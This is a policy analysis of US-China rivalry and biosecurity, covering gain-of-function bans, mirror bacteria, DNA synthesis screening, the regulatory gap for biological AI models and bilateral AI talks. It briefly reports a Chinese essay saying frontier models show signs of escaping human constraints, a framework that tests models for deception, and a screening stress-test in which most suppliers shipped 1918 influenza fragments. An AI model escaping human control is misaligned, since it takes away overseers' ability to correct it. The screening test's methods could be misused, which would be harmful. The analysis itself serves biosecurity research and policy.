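The usual argument about competition is that work and talent will go abroad. In research, funding often determines where they go. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025), a commentary on a different kind of dangerous biology, warns that scientists might "simply find a different, willing funder". It uses this risk to argue for getting more funders to agree to a limit, and does not oppose the limit itself.

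In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused new funding for some gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new review system was ready. Rivalry with China played no obvious part in imposing the pause, which suggests that a government can limit risky research without such rivalry. But the 2026 ban goes further, because it covers every pathogen and has no end date.

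The best-known cases give little support to the idea that the pause drove research abroad. Two of the most prominent scientists in the field, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, already had laboratories outside the United States. Both used American money, so the pause restrained work in the Netherlands as well as in the United States. American officials later approved new experiments by both scientists.

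Chinese scientists also did this kind of research before the pause. In 2013, a team in Harbin reported making 127 hybrids of bird flu and pandemic human flu, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs. NIH's grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that shared the money with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, also predated the pause by several months. The grant shows that American money could support risky work in China, but not that a ban caused the work to move there.

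A few prominent cases can't rule out a quieter shift, such as a young virologist taking a job in another country. It is even harder to tell what has happened since 2025, because the Trump administration has cut support for science in many other ways, and a virologist who left the United States might have left even without the order.

Driving experiments abroad could do more harm than driving users to foreign AI models, because some laboratories are less safe than others. If, for illustration, a foreign laboratory were three times as likely as a domestic one to have a serious accident, a ban would make the world less safe once more than a third of the banned work moved there. But when users switch to an equivalent foreign AI model, limits on domestic models usually just achieve less. Supporters of a ban on risky experiments therefore have a strong reason to want other countries to join, and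 the US policy does encourage a worldwide halt.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life mostly uses only one. Natural proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, and DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to consume it, so it could spread through people, crops and ecosystems.

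Nobody has made one. Cuéllar and colleagues think it would probably take at least ten years, though a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might succeed sooner.

In December 2024, Science published a warning about mirror bacteria, accompanied by a technical report of about 300 pages. The 38 scientists behind it worked in nine countries, according to JCVI, an American research institute, and included two Nobel laureates (Think Global Health). They recommended that research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria "not be permitted" and that funders refuse to support it, in a passage reprinted by the campaign site GMWatch. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell but changed course after studying the risks.

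Chinese scientists co-wrote the paper. Tianjin University publicised its professor Zhang Weiwen's role, and the paper lists a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shanghai as an affiliation. A later review by Chen, Han and Mu in the Journal of Biosafety and Biosecurity, written mostly at Chinese institutions, proposes rules for mirror biology that become stricter as the risk rises. The warning therefore had some support in China, though we can't infer the Chinese government's view from this.

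Opposition also came from China. Zhu (2025), a comment in Nature by Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, argues that moratoria would be premature. Zhu's group spent nearly four years making a mirror-image protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest single chain reported so far. Since 2016 the group has also been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, and is still years from finishing. A whole bacterium would need hundreds to thousands of mirror-image components, all correctly assembled, and nobody can yet build even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Zhu proposes treating building such a cell as a checkpoint, because there would still be time afterwards to regulate mirror organisms.

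The two sides disagree more about the research that leads to dangerous organisms than about the organisms themselves. Zhu thinks that prohibiting the organisms should be uncontroversial, but wants to keep studying mirror molecules, which break down slowly in the body and could make long-lasting drugs. Cuéllar and colleagues reply that chemists can already make mirror molecules without a mirror bacterium. However, Zhu expects a mirror ribosome to speed up drug discovery drastically, and it would also be a step towards a living mirror cell. A ban on the finished organism would be easy to write but might come too late, and banning the ribosome to act earlier would do more harm to medicine.

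Neither the Carnegie commentary nor Zhu's article treats mirror biology as a national contest. Zhu declares competing interests and would lose much from strict limits, but does not argue that China would fall behind. An American opponent of limits could have pointed to Zhu's record-breaking protein fragment as a sign that China was winning. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that restraint should be easier with mirror bacteria than with nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage, because mirror bacteria have few apparent benefits and would probably also endanger the people and crops of the country that released them.

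Governments have still moved slowly. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but Britain's national research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The American policy of July 2026 went further, with a footnote that counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money can't pay for it. Some scientists told *Science* that this was premature.

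### Why did biological AI models escape?

The July 2026 policy applies to a laboratory that plans to make a dangerous pathogen, even if a computer designed it. But it does not prohibit "purely computational" research, including the design of new biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. The policy therefore bars funding for the rice study in Beijing, but not for a scientist in Boston who designs a more dangerous virus and never makes it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will convene a group to follow developments in AI and biology, which could lead to rules later.

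This falls just short of showing that race framing blocks limits on models. The same officials, in the same document, accepted a strict limit on experiments and declined one on computational work, but they never gave China as the reason for the exemption. The 2024 policy had not required oversight of purely computational work either, so the gap is older than this administration. Officials may have thought that a design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. The exception for entities of concern may just restate the general ban on funding research in China.

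The table compares the three technologies.

| | Gain-of-function research | Mirror bacteria | Biological AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials could step in | Before an experiment begins | Before scientists finish the enabling steps | Before release, though the misuse would come later |
| Main sources of money | Mostly federal, for human pathogens | Public and private research funders | Universities, companies and their funders |
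| China's place in the argument | Blamed for unsafe research | Hardly mentioned | Competitor |
| Apparent value of being ahead | Disputed, and low according to Trump's officials | Very low | High |
| Federal limit by December 2026 | Ban on federal funding | Ban on federal funding | None |

Having a foreign culprit probably helped get the gain-of-function ban adopted. It let an administration that dislikes regulation tighten the rules while attacking both its Democratic predecessors and China. But the 2014 pause had no such culprit, and neither did the ban on making mirror organisms, although that ban had the advantage of being part of an existing policy.

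Federal funding made the limits easier to impose, as it did with DNA screening, but it doesn't explain why models were exempt. Universities build most of these models, and the government could have attached similar conditions to their grants. Those conditions would have been harder to write, because a research proposal describes an experiment before reviewers decide whether to allow it, while a model's developer may not know how other people will use it.

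The best explanation for the pattern is how much officials valued being ahead in each kind of research. They restricted work that they thought brought the country little advantage and left alone work that might produce drugs, much as Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 but kept competing in nuclear ones. With so few cases, though, we can't tell whether this or the practical difficulty of regulating software explains the pattern.

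The ban on funding research in China is the limit most driven by rivalry, and it probably does the least for safety. Chinese scientists can still do the same experiments, because Chinese funders can replace much of the money. American grants let NIH set conditions and ask for records, but this gave it little control in practice, since the Wuhan institute did not provide the laboratory notebooks that NIH requested. Ending the grants does stop Americans from paying for work they can't inspect, and it may slow laboratories that relied on American expertise.

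The domestic ban is more likely to reduce risk, because it can prevent dangerous experiments in American laboratories whether or not China does the same. Some of that work might continue with private American funding, which is still legal and would be easier than moving the work abroad.

Officials could also aim limits on biological AI models at China, for example by excluding Chinese institutions from federally funded modelling projects, as the July policy already does for research conducted in China. That would do nothing about misuse by Americans, and it would hardly slow a Chinese laboratory if the project published its model's weights.

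## Does China restrain itself, and can the two countries cooperate?

People who cite the race with China to oppose American limits assume that China won't accept limits of its own, which is only partly true in biology. China has binding laws on dangerous research and has proposed banning the export of some techniques for modifying pathogens. But like the United States, it has no binding rule written for biological AI models.

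### What Chinese law requires

China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021, covers subjects including epidemics, laboratory safety, genetic data, bioterrorism and biological weapons. The law sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk research, and they must get approval for it or register it. Individuals may not buy or own any equipment or biological agent on an official control list, and organisations that buy them must register the purchase so that officials can trace it.

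An organisation that does prohibited research faces a fine of 1–10 million yuan (roughly $140,000 to $1.4 million), or more if the work was very profitable. Officials can also ban the people responsible from that kind of research for life. Since December 2023, a separate rule has required a second ethics review by outside experts for a few kinds of research, including the synthesis of new species that could greatly affect human health or the environment.

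None of these rules is aimed at biological AI models. A Chinese laboratory would probably need permission to make a dangerous virus designed by an AI model, but not to train or publish the model. The American policy of July 2026 has much the same gap.

China regulates public chatbots more closely than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. But the assessments mainly cover political and other illegal content, and the rules exempt models that developers use for research and do not offer to the public. That exemption covers much of what a university biology department does. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks but does not limit any biological use.

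### Advice on AI and biological weapons

Chinese guidance is more specific than the law. The national cybersecurity standards committee published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The first version advised developers to keep sensitive information about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons out of training data. The 2025 version warns that terrorists and extremists could use AI to learn how to make such weapons, and that existing controls might then stop working.

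This threat framing closely resembles the warning about malicious actors in the American AI Action Plan. The Chinese committee went further than the White House by recommending a limit on training data. But the advice is voluntary and was written for AI in general, so the developer of a model trained on viral genomes would have to decide whether those genomes count as sensitive weapons data.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is more detailed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, published it in July 2025. For biological threats and other dangers, it proposes "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. In an accompanying study, researchers tested leading Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed a red line, but they could not rule out that most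 had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. For a February 2026 update, researchers tested models for five other dangers, such as cyberattacks and deception, but not biological ones. The framework is voluntary and mainly covers general-purpose models.

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, from July 2021, are advice for scientists and their institutions. Tianjin University wrote them with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies. Under their ten principles, scientists should consider how others might misuse their work before they start it and when they publish it. China promoted the guidelines at the 2022 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, which did not formally endorse them. The guidelines show that Chinese and American specialists could agree on a text when relations between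 their governments were poor, but nobody checks whether scientists follow it.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, including 23 in AI and five in biomedicine. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, the AI items cover large language models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing, none of which is specifically biological. The commerce ministry justified the AI items by citing the danger of malicious code that could attack infrastructure or defence systems, and the need to keep AI under human control.

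The draft's biomedicine list would ban the export of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens and for enhancing them through directed serial passage, in which scientists grow a pathogen repeatedly and select for a trait. The commerce ministry says the export ban on these gain-of-function techniques would protect national biosecurity and human health. However, it would not stop anyone from using them within China. American policy does limit this kind of research inside the United States, mainly by refusing to fund it.

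The other four biomedicine items look more like commercial protection. They cover cell and gene therapies and a class of RNA-based drugs, where Chinese companies have become strong. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, who argues that updating the list helps stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology. Rivalry evidently leads China to adopt restrictions too, though mostly on what leaves the country.

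A biological AI model could still fall under the AI items if it were large enough. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, the draft would restrict core technology for any large model that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best. Even BioMap's xTrimo has only a twentieth of the parameters needed to meet that threshold. Another clause covers large models trained on China's "important data", which might include some genetic data, but such a rule would do more to keep the data from foreigners than to protect people from a virus.

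The draft also exempts AI technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, and would give companies near-automatic permission to make more technology open. A Chinese laboratory could therefore publish the weights of a biological model much as before.

Most of this is still a proposal. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries can change the list. But one part is already binding. The official notice, 商务部、科技部's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires exporters of any listed technology to register first and tell the government who will receive it and for what purpose.

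### What the Communist Party's journal published

In November 2026, Qiushi, the party's main theoretical journal, published an unusually alarming essay about AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. It describes two misuses of AI, fake recordings of politicians and automated attacks on cities' water and power systems, but does not discuss biological weapons.

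The essay also blames "certain countries" for treating too much of AI as a security matter and imposing repeated export controls. It argues that the resulting loss of trust has held up cooperation on open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. China has an interest in this argument because it wants American chip controls lifted. A companion article on Qiushi's website suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as public health monitoring. That could allow the two countries to work together on outbreaks, even if they don't cooperate on biological AI models.

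| Chinese document | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to biological AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Law, 2021 | Binding | Covers experiments and pathogens, not models as such |
| Rules on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Exempt research models not offered to the public |
| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Proposal, with registration already required | No AI category is specific to biology |
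| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | Official advice | Recommends leaving out weapons-related data |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, 2025 | Voluntary, from two research organisations | Sets warning levels, mainly for general-purpose models |
| Tianjin guidelines, 2021 | Voluntary | General principles for scientists |
| Qiushi essay, November 2026 | Statement | None |

### How well does China enforce its rules?

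The best-known penalties mostly predate the Biosecurity Law. In 2018, the science ministry publicised penalties against several organisations, including the genomics company BGI, for breaking its rules on human genetic material. In 2019, a leak at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou gave more than 10,000 people brucellosis, a bacterial disease. The authorities revoked the factory's licences for the vaccine and disciplined eight people. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison.

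The Chinese government acts when a scandal becomes public or when genetic data goes abroad. But there are few public examples of penalties under the 2021 law for dangerous work on pathogens. Scientists may be obeying the law, or officials may be punishing violations quietly or not at all. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and this matters for any agreement that depends on Chinese officials policing Chinese laboratories.

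China's record on COVID-19 adds to the doubt. In June 2025, an expert group at the World Health Organization complained that China still had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or enough information about safety at laboratories in Wuhan.

### Does China have a biological weapons programme?

In its 2024 annual report on whether other countries keep their arms control promises, the US State Department said that China had continued biological activities with potential weapons uses, citing research on powerful toxins at military medical institutions. The department also believed that China had run an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, but lacked enough information to judge whether China had ever eliminated it.

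The same report concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes. The American accusation against China is only a suspicion that Washington hasn't been able to resolve, and the State Department published little of the evidence behind it. Research on toxins can also have an innocent purpose, such as developing antidotes.

China denies that it has ever had biological weapons and says it fully complies with the Biological Weapons Convention. It has made its own accusations about the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. UN officials said in 2022 that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

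Beijing has a better point about inspections. It supports a legally binding system for checking compliance with the convention. The Bush administration rejected a draft of such a system in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. China risks little by supporting inspections as long as Washington opposes them, so its support is only weak evidence of good faith. In September 2025, Trump told the United Nations that he would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", but he did not explain how it would work.

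If China does have a secret biological weapons programme, that is a good reason not to rely on an unverified promise, as with the Soviet Union. It is also a reason to restrict the weights of dangerous American models, which Chinese weapons scientists could otherwise download. In practice, people who frame AI as a race often conclude from the same distrust that the US should not restrict its models.

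### What Chinese DNA suppliers have promised

China has no national requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the largest market that lacks even national guidance. Britain has voluntary guidance, while the European Union and New Zealand are considering mandatory rules. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that informal contacts between officials help explain which governments acted, since China and India have large markets but weaker diplomatic engagement with the United States. That is plausible, but with so few countries it is hard to separate the effect of diplomacy from the countries' other differences.

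Some of the largest Chinese suppliers do screen orders. BGI and Tsingke Biotech belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that sets common screening rules. Members promise to compare gene orders with a database of regulated pathogens and to have an expert review any worrying match. They must also verify each customer's identity, keep records for at least eight years, and report suspicious orders to the authorities. These are serious commitments, but members attest to their own compliance, and no Chinese law requires them to honor these commitments.

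Consortium membership also does not guarantee that screening works. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped enough fragments to reconstruct the genome, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. American companies lead the consortium, so this failing is hardly specific to China.

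Smaller suppliers are a bigger worry. Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify from public information, though some of the others may screen without saying so. Zakaria and colleagues think cost and unclear rules, rather than opposition to screening, stop most of those that don't screen. If that is also true in China, persuasion and free software could do a lot to increase screening there.

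### Does mistrust stop warnings from crossing the border?

Mehta and Hopkins argue that growing mistrust between the United States and China can discourage suppliers and officials from sharing information about suspicious customers. That information is often essential for catching someone who tries one company after another.

An invented example shows how much sharing warnings across the border could matter. Suppose a buyer tries two American and two Chinese suppliers, and each has a 50% chance of spotting the problem. If the suppliers never share warnings, the buyer gets the DNA unless all four refuse, so the buyer has about a 94% chance of success. If a refusal alerts the other supplier in the same country, the buyer has only one real chance in each country, and the figure falls to 75%. If the warning also crosses the border, the first refusal ends the attempt, and the figure falls to 50%.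 In this example, sharing warnings only within each country loses more than half of the benefit of sharing them across the border.

Mehta and Hopkins don't describe an actual case of a warning that went unsent, and any such case would probably be secret. There is better evidence that cooperation in public health has suffered. In March 2020, Reuters reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in Beijing from about 47 to 14 over the previous three years, though the cuts may have had more to do with budgets than with rivalry. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their long-standing agreement on science and technology but limited it to basic research, in direct response to American worries about helping a competitor.

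Race framing is less clearly to blame for the problem with warnings. An official who only wants American biotechnology to stay ahead loses nothing by telling China about a suspected terrorist, but one who thinks China may have a weapons programme has reason to stay silent, because a warning reveals what American screening can detect and may tip off the customer. Talk of stopping an attack could therefore harm this kind of cooperation more than talk of winning the race.

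China's Data Security Law is also an obstacle. It forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval, so a Chinese supplier that trusted the FBI would still take a legal risk by alerting it directly.

### What the talks have produced

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement produced a public commitment on biology. The two countries had come closer in November 2023, when they joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories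 expressed particular concern about AI risks in biotechnology, but the declaration required no action.

Unofficial talks have been more specific. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed several red lines for AI, including that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the Biological Weapons Convention. The signatories included some of the best-known AI researchers in both countries. They could not bind their governments or employers, but they showed that the subject was not too sensitive to discuss.

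Official talks resumed under Trump. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries agreed to new talks about AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that such talks could give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, a reason to cooperate that even a committed competitor might accept. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

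Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) notes that, by China's account, Xi told Trump the two sides could work together to prevent AI misuse. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the agreement, and neither quoted passage mentions biology.

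The next round of talks was due in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But the governments had not yet said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The channel could in principle carry a warning about a biological threat, but the developer of an open biological model would rarely have anything to report because it can't see the model's users.

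These agreements are evidence against the strongest claim about race framing, that it prevents talks altogether. An administration that made global dominance the goal of its AI policy still agreed to discuss AI risks with China. Race framing may have delayed the talks or kept them vague, but the Biden administration's talks produced nothing public on biology either.

### Proposals for working together

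Goldsmith proposes that the United States build a system for gathering intelligence on biological threats, which would monitor open-source communities and the dark web for people collaborating on dangerous biological models. The United States would work mainly with allies but should not rule out exchanging intelligence with China. Goldsmith also wants common standards for screening the private development of dangerous agents, including shared criteria for judging risk and rules on what to report, and would invite China to help write them.

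The common standards look much more achievable than the intelligence exchange. The two countries' scientists have already worked together on the Tianjin guidelines and the warning about mirror bacteria, and agreeing on which sequences are dangerous would not require either government to reveal its sources. Exchanging intelligence would mean trusting the other side with names and methods. A modest first step might be for each country to tell the other when it finds an open model with an especially dangerous ability, since both would be at risk from it. But officials would have to be sure that the other country would not use the model.

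Mehta and Hopkins have a different answer to mistrust. They would rely on access to the American market, which can change Chinese suppliers' behaviour without Beijing's agreement. The European Union may add to the pressure with a proposed law that would make screening compulsory for everyone who sells synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

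This reply works only for suppliers that sell abroad, and only if the market stays open to companies that behave well. In December 2025, Congress passed a law known as the BIOSECURE Act, which will restrict federal agencies and grant recipients from buying equipment and services from listed Chinese biotechnology companies. BGI is likely to be listed. If BGI loses those customers no matter how carefully it screens, it will have less reason to screen. Here, rivalry with China directly weakens a biosecurity measure, although the law's supporters say they are also protecting Americans' genetic data.

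Market rules can make a Chinese supplier check its orders, but they don't give it a safe way to warn an American competitor about a suspicious customer. Zakaria and colleagues point to proposals for legally protected information sharing that would allow such warnings. They also describe free screening software from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation based in Switzerland partly so that no country will see it as belonging to a rival. A similarly neutral body could pass on warnings if Chinese and American law both allowed suppliers to talk to it.
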